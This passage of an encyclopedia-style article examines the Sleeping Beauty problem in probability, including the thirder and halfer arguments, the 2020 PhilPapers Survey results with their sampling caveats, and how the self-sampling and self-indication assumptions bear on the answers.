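# The 2020 PhilPapers Survey result on the Sleeping Beauty problem and its use in anthropic debates

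## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the arguments for one-third and one-half

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and memory. On Sunday some researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After the Monday waking they give her a drug that erases her memory of it, so that a Tuesday waking would feel to her exactly like a Monday one. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads? (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.)

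People who answer one-third are called thirders, and people who answer one-half are called halfers. Philosophers have argued over the two answers since 2000 and remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 28% of those who gave an answer chose one-third and 19% chose one-half. The puzzle attracts so much work because it involves self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is, such as "today is Monday". The standard rules of probability were made for beliefs about what the world is like, and it is unclear how to extend them to beliefs about one's own place in it.

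The puzzle has roots in both philosophy and game theory. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagined a huge hotel with a drugged sleeper in every room. In a hard version of the game, the organisers wake a sleeper only if 75 coin tosses match a preset pattern, and in an easy version they wake everybody. Zuboff argued that anyone who wakes should infer that the organisers played the easy game. According to Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, the puzzle with a single sleeper comes from other, unpublished work by Zuboff. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave it its name. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) analysed a problem with the same structure. They described one way of forming beliefs that gives each of the three possible wakings 1/3, and another that gives the heads waking 1/2 and each tails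 waking 1/4. They had no firm view about which was right.

### Elga's argument for one-third

A quick case for 1/3 appeals to frequencies. Repeat the experiment 100 times and Beauty will wake about 150 times, 50 of them after heads. Halfers reply that one should count tosses, and half of the tosses land heads. Elga therefore offers a proof that does not depend on what one counts. On waking, Beauty knows that she is in one of three situations:

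- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Suppose that Beauty, just after waking, learned that the coin had landed tails. She would know that she was in T1 or T2. These feel the same to her and belong to the same course of events, so she should give them equal credence. Learning "tails" only rules out H1 and doesn't change the ratio between her credences in T1 and T2, so P(T1) = P(T2) must also have held before she learned it.

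The researchers will wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they can toss the coin on Monday night, and Elga holds that her credence in heads should be the same whether they toss it before or after waking her. Suppose they wait, and Beauty learns that it is Monday. The coin is fair and has not been tossed yet, so her credence in heads should now be 1/2. Learning that it is Monday rules out only T2, so P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are then equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3. Heads is true only in H1, so Beauty's credence in heads when she first wakes should be 1/3.

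Most objections are to this second step. One possible defense is the Principal Principle, the rule that one's credence should match the known chance of an event. But the rule exempts people who have other information bearing on the outcome, and Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, points out that "it is Monday" may be such information. Whether it is depends on the solution to the puzzle, so the rule cannot justify the step without first assuming a solution.

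Elga also accepts a strange consequence of his answer. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, but she is certain that on Monday it will be 1/3. By then she will have learned nothing that rules out any possible course of events, and the drug will not yet have affected her memory. Elga explains that by Monday the date has become relevant to her credence in heads. That credence is 1/2 conditional on its being Monday and 0 conditional on its being Tuesday. The average, weighted by her credences of 2/3 in Monday and 1/3 in Tuesday, is 1/3.

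This breaks Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires people to adopt today any credence they are certain they will rationally hold tomorrow, and halfers count that against the thirders. Winkler (2017), in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, a survey of the debate for mathematicians, replies that the principle fails in ordinary cases where people lose track of time. For example, Fred lies awake without a clock, listening for a siren that will sound at 7:00 if there is a snow day. As the silence goes on, he grows less confident that the siren will come. Fred knows beforehand that his credence at 6:59 will be lower than it is now, but he has no reason to lower it yet.

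### Lewis's reply and the double halfers

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake, so Lewis argued that waking gives her no such evidence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, puts this in terms of Bayes' theorem. The probability of waking is 1 if the coin lands heads and 1 overall, so conditioning on waking leaves her credence in heads at 1/2.

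Lewis agreed with Elga that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence, which makes them 1/4 each. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads must therefore rise to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Lewis accepted this result, arguing that learning the day gives Beauty evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it" (quoted in Bostrom).

Many readers find it hard to believe that Beauty, on learning that it is Monday, should give a fair coin a two-thirds chance of landing heads when the researchers may not have tossed it yet. Bostrom also questions whether Lewis's view is consistent. If learning "it is Monday" can give Beauty evidence about the toss, even though it concerns only her own location, then learning "I am now inside the experiment, and it is no longer Sunday" might do so too. Lewis gave no reason for counting the first as evidence but not the second.

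Double halfers try to keep what is attractive in both views. They hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, as Lewis does, and still 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday, as Elga does.

| Position | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

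Double halfers must say that conditioning, the usual way of updating on evidence, does not apply to news about the date. If Beauty gives any credence to its being Tuesday, then conditioning on its being Monday removes some of her credence in tails and none of her credence in heads, so her credence in heads has to rise above 1/2. Mikaël Cozic, for one, has proposed a different updating rule.

A variant by Michael Titelbaum poses a problem for double halfers. The researchers also toss a coin on Tuesday, with no effect on Beauty, and she considers how likely it is that today's toss lands heads. If her credences are 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday, her answer is 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8, even though the coin is fair and she seems to know nothing special about it. If each credence is 1/3, her answer is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. Joel Pust has denied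 that the case is a problem for halfers in particular. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that it is a problem for double halfers but not for thirders.

### Whether waking is evidence

Elga conceded to the halfers that Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes, but many later thirders reject this concession. Winkler reports that Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius each supported 1/3 with a case in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. If it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, they tell her so after fifteen minutes. When she wakes, she gives credence 1/4 to each of the four combinations of day and coin result. If fifteen minutes pass and she is told nothing, she rules out heads and Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes 1/3. These thirders say that in the original problem, Beauty can rule out the same possibility because she is awake.

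Halfers object that in the original problem Beauty can never consider "heads and Tuesday" possible, since she would be asleep then. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, tries to make this possible by letting her dream. In a lucid dream, Beauty knows that she is dreaming. She cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, and the coin doesn't affect whether she dreams, so she gives each of the four combinations of coin result and day a probability of 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads and Tuesday, and her probability for heads becomes 1/3.

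The dispute remains open after a quarter of a century. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends Lewis's numbers by treating the puzzle as one about how to compensate for a faulty memory. On Sunday, Beauty should choose the updating rule that will make her later credences as accurate as possible on average, and in Schwarz's version of the experiment that rule gives 1/2. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies that the result depends on when the researchers give the drug, a detail nobody had thought important. It is 1/2 if they give the drug only after tails, as in Schwarz's version, but 1/3 in Lewis's wording and 3/7 in Elga's. Ackermans then repairs the rule so that it gives 1/2 in all three versions, and calls the result the most plausible defence of Lewis, though not a successful one. A halfer can still reject the comparison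 with dreams on the ground that norms of rational belief do not apply to sleepers.

### Bets, and the suspicion of ambiguity

Thirders often appeal to betting. In Winkler's version, Beauty is offered a bet at every waking that loses her $3 if the coin landed heads and gains her $2 if it landed tails. If her credence in heads is 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents and accepts, but if it is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. Accepting is the better policy, since over the whole experiment she loses $3 after heads and gains $4 after tails.

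Halfers reply that the bet pays twice if the coin lands tails. A halfer who realises that she will make the same choice at both wakings can count tails as a gain of $4, so she too accepts the bet while keeping her credence at 1/2. On this view, her acceptance reflects how often she is paid and doesn't reveal her credence. The reply requires her to treat her present choice as evidence of what she does at the other waking, which evidential decision theory allows and causal decision theory does not. Vincent Conitzer has constructed sets of bets on which even halfers who use evidential decision theory lose money.

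Betting arguments have continued to appear. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, finds that a Beauty who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible should also bet as a thirder. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out what Beauty should do without assigning her a probability, and finds that the right decision depends on how much she cares about her other selves. If that is correct, a good bet is weak evidence for any particular credence.

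Some writers conclude that the two camps are answering different questions. Berry Groisman compared the experiment to filling a box with one green ball after heads and two red balls after tails. Over many tosses, a green ball goes in half of the time, but someone who draws from the full box gets green only a third of the time. On this view, "the coin landed heads when tossed" would have probability 1/2 and "this is a waking that follows heads" would have probability 1/3. But when Beauty is awake in a particular experiment, each statement is true exactly when the other is, and Winkler doubts that most mathematicians would allow equivalent events to have different probabilities. Defenders of the ambiguity view have to say that the two statements belong to different sets of possibilities, which brings back the question of which set Beauty should use.

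### The same answers from SSA and SIA

The two answers follow from two general rules in the study of anthropic reasoning, which asks what a person may infer from being an observer. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in one's reference class. A reference class is the set of observers, or moments of observation, from which one treats oneself as randomly selected. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should reason as if randomly selected from all possible observers, each weighted by the probability that they exist. SIA therefore favours hypotheses with more observers in one's situation.

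The names come from Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), where SIA has a slightly different sense. In the book, SIA is an instruction, added to SSA, to treat one's own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers. People now use SIA to mean Bostrom's SSA and SIA together, according to the online entry *Self-Indication Assumption*.

The rules apply to Beauty if each waking counts as an observer and the reference class is her wakings in the experiment. SSA assigns 1/2 to each outcome of the toss, then divides that credence among the wakings that occur under that outcome. The one heads waking gets 1/2 and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each, so her credence in heads is 1/2. SIA gives all three possible wakings equal weight, because each would occur with probability 1/2. Each gets 1/3, so her credence in heads is 1/3. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in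 heads rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA. The SSA values match Lewis's row in the table, and the SIA values match Elga's.

SSA's answer of 1/2 depends on that narrow reference class. Suppose the class also contains M other moments of observation, which exist however the coin lands. A random pick from the class is then one of Beauty's wakings with probability 1/(M + 1) after heads and 2/(M + 2) after tails, so by Bayes' theorem her credence in heads is (M + 2)/(3M + 4). This is 1/2 when M = 0 and about 0.34 when M = 100, and it approaches 1/3 as M grows. A follower of SSA can thus end up very close to the thirders' answer. SIA's answer does not depend on the choice of reference class, provided the class includes every waking that Beauty cannot tell from her own.

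The gap between the rules widens when tails brings more wakings. If tails brings N wakings on successive days, SSA with the narrow class still gives heads 1/2, because the tails half is only split into N pieces of 1/(2N). SIA gives equal weight to all N + 1 possible wakings, one of which follows heads, so it gives heads 1/(N + 1). *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), which defends the thirder position, arrives at the same formula. In the extreme case that Bostrom uses against the thirders, tails brings 1,000,001 wakings, so Beauty's credence in heads falls to 1/1,000,002 and she is almost certain that a fair coin, which may not have been tossed yet, will land tails.

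Lewis's position also has an extreme consequence when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credence in heads becomes (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/(2N)), or N/(N + 1), so with the same million wakings she is almost certain of heads. She infers from her early place in a possibly long series that the series is short. The Doomsday Argument applies the same inference to the order of human births.

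## What the survey asked and how philosophers answered

David Bourget of Western University and David Chalmers of New York University ran the 2020 PhilPapers Survey online from 15 October to 16 November 2020. PhilPapers is an index of philosophical writing, and its sister site PhilPeople keeps a directory of philosophers and their departments. Bourget and Chalmers used that directory to select a target population of 7,685 people, invited them all by email, and sent two reminders to those who had not replied. A total of 1,785 people, or 23%, completed the survey.

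The target population consisted of 6,112 philosophers with permanent or tenure-track posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and 1,573 who worked elsewhere and had published in English. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers therefore describe the respondents as English-speaking philosophers from around the world. More than half of the respondents (1,004) worked in the United States, and 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, in which the Sleeping Beauty debate has taken place.

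The survey had 100 philosophical questions, too many to make them all compulsory. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, every respondent was given 40 main questions and ten of the other 60, which were often more specialised. Each of those 60 went to a random sixth of respondents. After the 50 compulsory questions, respondents could answer as many of the remaining 50 as they liked. About half of the respondents (925) completed all 100, and 522 stopped at 50.

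The Sleeping Beauty problem was one of the 60 additional questions. About 300 people were randomly assigned it, and about 830 more saw it because they chose to continue the survey.

The 2020 figures can't show whether thirders are becoming more or less common, because Bourget and Chalmers's earlier survey, in 2009, did not ask about Sleeping Beauty. *PhilPapers Survey 2020*, the planning document that Chalmers put online before the 2020 launch, lists the 30 questions asked in 2009.

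### The wording

Respondents read the question "woken once if heads, woken twice if tails, credence in heads on waking?" under the title "Sleeping beauty". The two answers offered were one-third and one-half. An earlier draft in the planning document had "what's your credence", which the final version shortened. PhilPapers told respondents in its launch announcement that it had kept the questions "as simple as possible", following the model of the 2009 survey.

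The short version leaves out the memory loss, which the puzzle depends on. Without it, Beauty would know on Monday what day it was because she would remember no earlier waking, and her credence in heads would be 1/2, as it was on Sunday. On Tuesday she would remember Monday and be certain of tails. Someone who had never heard of the problem and took the wording literally would therefore have a good reason to answer one-half without being a halfer in the sense that matters to the debate.

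The wording also omits that the coin is fair and that Beauty knows the plan. Bourget and Chalmers evidently relied on respondents to recognise the problem by its name, and gave those who didn't the option "insufficiently familiar with the issue". This probably excluded most respondents who would have answered from the wording alone, but we can't tell whether it excluded all of them.

The "one-half" answer also includes both followers of Lewis and double halfers, because the survey covered only Beauty's credence on waking. The 80 people who chose it may be any mixture of the two.

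Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it. The published percentages add the two together, so they don't distinguish firm views from slight preferences. Respondents could also judge each answer separately, write in an alternative, or say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter.

### The count

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 429 people answered the question. Of these, 119 (27.7%) accepted or leaned toward one-third, 80 (18.6%) accepted or leaned toward one-half, and 230 (53.6%) gave some other answer. Another 702 people, 62% of the 1,131 who saw the question, skipped it or said they were insufficiently familiar with it. PhilPapers reports the 702 as a single figure, so it is unclear how many didn't know the problem and how many skipped it for some other reason.

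The Sleeping Beauty question drew the fewest answers in the survey. The next fewest, 478, went to a question about the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice, is a closer comparison. About 40% of respondents skipped it or said they did not know it well enough. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that at least half of the target population would recognise, and Sleeping Beauty seems not to have met that standard.

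The "other" answers matter more than usual here, because they make up over half of the total. Among the questions designed for a single answer, no other had so large a share; the next highest was 45%, for a question about the strongest argument for theism. Bensinger (2021), in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary for readers of the forum LessWrong, breaks the group down. Of the 429 people who answered:

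- 40% (about 170 people) were agnostic or undecided.
- 8% (about 34) said that the question was too unclear to answer.
- 3% (about 13) said that there was no fact of the matter.
- 1% (about 4) accepted an alternative view.

The small remainder is due to rounding and rarer responses.

"Undecided" was the most common answer, well ahead of one-third. Respondents who chose "undecided" could instead have said that they didn't know the problem, so presumably most of them knew something about it and still would not pick a side. The survey did not measure how closely they had followed the arguments.

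The survey found little support for the idea that both answers are right, each to a different question. Respondents could endorse both numbers, but nobody did, since the percentages PhilPapers reports for Sleeping Beauty are the same with and without people who endorsed more than one option. Philosophers who suspect an ambiguity may instead have said that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter. About one in nine respondents gave one of those two answers.

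### One result, three headlines

The same 119 people can be a majority, a large minority or a tenth of philosophers, depending on whom one counts them against.

| Share of | Number of people | One-third | One-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who took a side | 199 | 60% | 40% |
| Those who gave any answer | 429 | 28% | 19% |
| Those who saw the question | 1,131 | 10.5% | 7.1% |

All three rows are correct, but they support different claims. Most respondents who took a side were thirders. Most respondents overall were not, since even among those who gave an answer, including "undecided", only 28% chose one-third. People usually quote that figure, and it is fair to use if the 40% who were undecided appear next to it. Otherwise a reader may suppose that the other 72% were halfers.

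The lowest figures, 10.5% and 7.1%, are the ones to compare with the corrected results below, because when Bourget and Chalmers adjust for bias, their total includes people who skipped a question or were unfamiliar with it.

### Who chose to answer

Bourget and Chalmers warn that the raw results are not an accurate guide to the views of the target population. One reason is respondent bias, since the 23% who completed the survey may differ from the 77% who did not. The other, which they call enthusiast bias, affects only the 60 additional questions. Most people who saw any given one of these had volunteered to answer more than their first 50 questions, and they may differ from those who stopped there. The volunteers were slightly more likely to be men, to work in the analytic tradition and to specialise in metaphysics or epistemology.

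A simple way to remove enthusiast bias is to exclude the volunteers and look only at the First-50 group, the people who got the question among their 50 compulsory ones. Since the draw was random, this group should be a fair sample of everyone who completed the survey. In this group, 11.3% chose one-third and 6.8% chose one-half. The thirders lead by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 when the volunteers are included, so the volunteers did not create the lead.

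Respondent bias is harder to deal with, because little is known about people who never replied. Bourget and Chalmers estimated the target population's specialisms from publication records and its gender balance from first names, then compared these estimates with the respondents. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, while historians of philosophy and women were each under-represented by about a quarter. They then gave more weight to respondents from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented ones.

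With this weighting added, the First-50 figures fall to 9.8% for one-third and 5.9% for one-half. Both probably drop because the weighting reduces the influence of epistemologists and metaphysicians, who are more likely than most philosophers to know the problem. The ratio between the two answers hardly changes. Among those who took a side, thirders make up 60% in the raw count and 62% in the First-50 group, both before and after the weighting.

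The lead therefore remains after every correction that Bourget and Chalmers made, but the corrected figures are based on very few people. A sixth of 1,785 is about 298, and 11.3% and 6.8% of that are roughly 34 thirders and 20 halfers. Weighting cannot add information, and it makes the result depend more on the few respondents from under-represented fields. It also corrects only for specialism and gender. If philosophers who like probability puzzles were more willing to complete a long questionnaire, for example, neither correction would fully remove the resulting bias.

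Bourget and Chalmers also tested whether seeing one question first changed the answers to another. Across all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions, they found two order effects that passed a strict threshold. Neither involved Sleeping Beauty, although with so few answers only a large effect would have shown up.

### How much could be chance

A rough margin of error helps in judging the gap between 119 and 80. Suppose that the 199 people who took a side were a random sample from a large population of philosophers with a view on the problem. The share of thirders among them is 119/199, or 59.8%. The standard error of that share is

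√(0.598 × 0.402 / 199) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 6.8 points, which gives a range from 53% to 67%. An even split lies outside the range. If the population were in fact evenly divided, a sample of this size would produce a gap of 39 or more, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

The same calculation for the First-50 group gives weaker evidence of a thirder lead. With about 34 thirders and 20 halfers, the thirder share is 63%, with a margin of error of about 13 points (50% to 76%). An evenly divided population would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time. This group is the closest the data comes to a random sample, but it is too small to establish by itself that thirders are ahead.

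Even the larger calculation, which gives 6.8 points, allows only for chance in sampling. It treats the 199 as a random sample, but most of the target population never replied, and nearly three-quarters of the 199 chose to answer questions beyond the required ones. It also treats their opinions as independent, although philosophers learn puzzles from the same teachers and argue about them with the same colleagues. Bensinger makes this point about small groups in the Newcomb results, where a single email thread in one department could have persuaded several people at once.

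The undecided respondents are a larger source of uncertainty than the sampling. If the roughly 170 agnostics had been forced to choose and about 61% of them had picked one-half, the lead for one-third would have disappeared. Nothing in the survey indicates which answer they would have picked.

### Figures by specialism

Bensinger also gives the answers by area of specialisation. These figures cover only what Bourget and Chalmers call the 2009-comparable departments, 100 leading departments that they chose by criteria similar to those of the 2009 survey to compare the two years. Of the 2,407 philosophers in these departments, 648 completed the survey and 191 answered the Sleeping Beauty question. The group has a larger share of analytic philosophers and of people working in the United Kingdom than the target population does.

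The head counts below are worked out from Bensinger's percentages, and those in the top row are approximate.

| Group | Answered | One-third | One-half | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers in these departments | 191 | 27% (52) | 20% (38) | 42% (80) |
| Epistemologists | 70 | 33% (23) | 20% (14) | 40% (28) |
| Logicians and philosophers of logic | 28 | 36% (10) | 14% (4) | 36% (10) |
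| Philosophers of cognitive science | 18 | 28% (5) | 22% (4) | 44% (8) |
| Decision theorists | 13 | 54% (7) | 8% (1) | 23% (3) |
| Philosophers of mathematics | 6 | 50% (3) | 17% (1) | 33% (2) |

Bensinger's figures for the whole target population match PhilPapers' own on this question. The commentary contains slips elsewhere. For example, it gives 1,468 answers to the question of whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, while PhilPapers gives 998.

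The decision theorists' split of 54% to 8% represents only seven people against one. Two more accepted an alternative view and three were undecided. A single change of mind would move either percentage by almost eight points. If decision theorists in general were evenly divided, eight chosen at random would still split seven to one or more unevenly about 7% of the time.

Epistemologists are the largest group of specialists in the table, and Chalmers's planning document lists the problem under epistemology. Their answers were close to those of philosophers overall. Among those who took a side, 62% of epistemologists were thirders, compared with 58% of all philosophers in these departments. The share of epistemologists who were undecided, 40%, was also similar to that of their colleagues.

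Any claim that specialists favour one-third by a wider margin than other philosophers therefore depends mainly on the decision theorists and logicians. These two groups gave 22 answers that took a side, 17 for one-third and 5 for one-half. Those answers may come from fewer than 22 people, because respondents could name more than one area of specialisation, and anyone who named both decision theory and logic would be counted twice.

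## Use of the result in the dispute between SSA and SIA

Thirders outnumbered halfers in the survey, and SIA implies that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print from these facts that philosophers lean toward SIA, or that SIA is therefore probably right.

### Who cites the survey

Bensinger's *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* comes closest to using the result in the dispute between SSA and SIA. The post gives the 28% and 19% figures under a heading that includes "anthropics", but Bensinger draws no conclusion from them about either view and moves straight on to a question about cosmology.

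Two long defences of SIA have appeared since the results came out. Neither cites the survey, and both rely on reasons for the answer of 1/3 rather than on how many people give it. Carlsmith's doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), counts that answer among the good implications of SIA that any better theory should keep. Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) argues that halfers must accept absurd predictions, and takes this as support for SIA because SIA implies 1/3.

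Writers on the Sleeping Beauty problem make claims about which position is more popular, but they draw them from sources other than the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. In *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, Burock (2022) says that thirders seem to be ahead and cites remarks by three other authors, including Winkler's 2017 judgement that the thirder position had become the dominant view. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* also calls one-third "the dominant position", and its reference list does not include the survey.

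In the survey, thirders lead halfers by 60% to 40% among those who took a side. "Dominant" is too strong for the thirder answer, which 28% of respondents gave. Alastair Wilson, whom Burock quotes, calls the halfer answer "unpopular", which is also too strong.

The popularity of 1/3 matters more in the philosophy of quantum mechanics. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some world. Peter Lewis argued that believers in many worlds must answer 1/2 if the researchers use a quantum coin, and that this is a problem for them because it conflicts with the usual answer of 1/3. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* removes the conflict by rejecting 1/3 in both cases. The conflict is a problem for the interpretation only if 1/3 is correct, so the popularity of 1/3 supports Lewis's objection only if popularity is evidence of truth.

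### Reaching one-third without SIA

SIA implies an answer of 1/3, but a philosopher can reach that answer without accepting SIA. The survey included no questions about SIA or SSA.

SSA with a broad reference class, for example, brings Beauty's credence in heads very close to 1/3. Such a class is easy to construct, since it could include Beauty's life before the experiment and everyone else's lives. A philosopher who reasons this way would naturally choose "one-third" in the survey while rejecting SIA.

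Carlsmith uses an example to show how much SSA's answer depends on the reference class. God tosses a fair coin, creating one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, and ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. Under SIA your credence in heads should be 1/11, because there is one human you might be after heads and ten after tails. Under SSA your credence depends on the fraction of the reference class that shares your situation after each outcome. If the class contains only humans, that fraction is 1 either way, and your credence stays at 1/2. If it also contains chimpanzees, the fraction is 1/10 after heads and 1 after tails, so your credence falls to 1/11, the same as under SIA. Carlsmith objects that nothing determines which class is right.

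Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, takes a different route, which needs no reference class. Beauty should condition on everything she remembers and perceives, but express it without words like "I" and "now". Her evidence is then that somebody, at some time, has exactly these experiences. Suppose that any given waking has probability p of matching her present experience in every detail, down to the noises outside the window. After heads there is one waking, so the probability of a match is p. After tails there are two, and if their details vary independently, the probability of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². By Bayes' theorem, her credence in heads is

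p / (p + 2p − p²) = 1/(3 − p).

Since p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1/3. If all wakings were certain to be exactly alike, p would be 1 and the answer would be 1/2.

Titelbaum has a similar but simpler case. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die on Sunday. If the number is odd, the friend shows her a red paper if she wakes on Monday and a blue one if she wakes on Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are swapped. Beauty wakes and sees red. The coin and the die have four equally likely combinations, and she can rule out only heads with an even number, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. Seeing blue would have the same effect. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* objects that red and blue do not exclude each other, because after tails Beauty sees both, and that her credence before she looks can therefore still be 1/2. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't help the halfer much, because Beauty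 always sees one of the two colours and her credence then becomes 1/3.

Neal's rule agrees with SIA in many cases but not all. If a world has N observers, each with probability p of having your exact experiences, the probability that somebody has them is roughly Np when Np is small. Doubling the population then doubles the probability, as it would under SIA. But a probability can't exceed 1, so once a world is so large that somebody is almost certain to have your experiences, making it larger hardly changes the probability. Someone who follows Neal's rule is therefore a thirder who disagrees with SIA when the hypotheses concern very large universes.

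### From wakings to people

Other thirders may accept 1/3 for Beauty but refuse to apply the same reasoning to the creation of people. Beauty exists however the coin lands, and she remembers going to sleep on Sunday. The coin affects only how often she wakes. SIA also covers cases in which the coin determines who exists. In Carlsmith's main example, you wake in a white room and read that God tossed a fair coin, creating one person if it landed heads and a million people in identical rooms if it landed tails. Under SIA, your credence in heads should be 1/1,000,001. Unlike Beauty, you did not exist before the toss, and a thirder may doubt that your existence counts as evidence in the way that a waking does.

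Defenders of SIA reply that the two cases have the same structure. If the rooms are numbered and room 1 is occupied however the coin lands, both steps of Elga's proof carry over. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you should give equal credence to each of the million rooms. If you learned that you were in room 1, your credence in heads should be 1/2, since God could have created you first and tossed the coin afterwards. All 1,000,001 possibilities must therefore have equal credence. Carlsmith builds the parallel into the definitions by applying SSA and SIA to "observer-moments", meaning observers at particular times, so that being unsure whether you are Bob today or Bob tomorrow is treated the same way as being unsure whether you are Bob or Sam.

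A thirder who rejects SIA has to say which step of the argument for one third fails when the wakings belong to different people. This is harder in intermediate cases. Suppose that after tails the researchers let Beauty sleep through Tuesday and instead wake an exact duplicate of her, with all her memories. It would be strange if the right credence in heads changed because a duplicate had taken her place.

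The parallel can also be used against thirders. Bostrom argues that if the 1/3 answer commits them to SIA, they inherit any problems with SIA. Even if the commitment is real, many of the 119 thirders in the survey may not have noticed it or may reject it, so the number of thirders can't be read as the number of people who accept SIA.

The 80 halfers also can't be counted as followers of SSA, because an unknown number of them are double halfers. SSA with a narrow reference class gives Lewis's answers, and double halfers reject one of those answers.

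### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The main reason for a thirder not to accept SIA is a case Bostrom describes in *Anthropic Bias*. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, T1 and T2, which their evidence supports equally. The universe contains 10²⁴ observers if T1 is true and 10³⁶ if T2 is true. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore about a trillion times as likely under SIA.

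The philosopher would be hard to persuade even if the physicists ran the experiment. If the result were a million times more probable under T1, the odds would still favour T2 by a million to one. For someone who uses SSA with a broad reference class, the same result would settle the matter, because SSA leaves the odds at 1 to 1 as long as the same fraction of observers would share our evidence under either theory. That person and the philosopher could both have answered "one-third" in the survey.

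Carlsmith thinks it may be worth accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, partly because SSA has a similar problem. Adelstein illustrates this with archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived, all similar enough to us to be in our reference class. A follower of SSA must object that our being born so late would then be improbable. If the alternative is a total of 100 billion humans, one quadrillion would make our position about 10,000 times less probable, so the archaeologists would need very strong evidence to outweigh this. Grace (2011) replies similarly in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher*, using the version of Sleeping Beauty with a huge number of wakings. Both answers to that version are hard to believe, so Grace concludes that presumptuousness is no reason to prefer SSA.

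Adelstein also points out that nobody needs to be certain of SIA. If you give it 90% credence, and give the other 10% to a rule that treats T1 and T2 as equally likely, your credence in T2 is about 95%, which is high, but the experiment is still worth running.

In Adelstein's own case against halfers, Beauty wakes on the first day, and somebody plays ten hands of poker that evening. If all ten are royal flushes, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸, she never wakes again. Otherwise she wakes every day for ever. A halfer who wakes is almost certain that the wakings will be endless. Then she learns that it is the first day. If the wakings were endless and every day were equally likely, the probability of its being the first would be zero, so she must become certain that ten royal flushes are coming. This is a serious problem for Lewis's followers, who condition on the date in the usual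 way. Double halfers can avoid it, but only by refusing to do so.

Adelstein holds that SIA never leads to predictions of this sort. It can make you confident that some past event led to the existence of many people, but not that a future game of chance will go a particular way. Adelstein considers confidence about the past an ordinary inference from evidence, like concluding from historical records that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Critics will answer that historical records are a familiar kind of evidence, while the philosopher has only the fact of existing. The two sides disagree about whether that fact is evidence at all, as do many halfers and thirders.

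### A two-coin case against one halfer rule

Halfers have had trouble extending their answer to other cases. Under one proposal, the Halfer Rule, Beauty should update her beliefs about the coin only on what she learns about the world, not on what she learns about her own place in it. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) tests this rule with two fair coins, one for Monday and one for Tuesday. Beauty wakes on both days, sees that day's coin, and forgets the first waking before the second. Conitzer asks how confident she should be that the two coins match.

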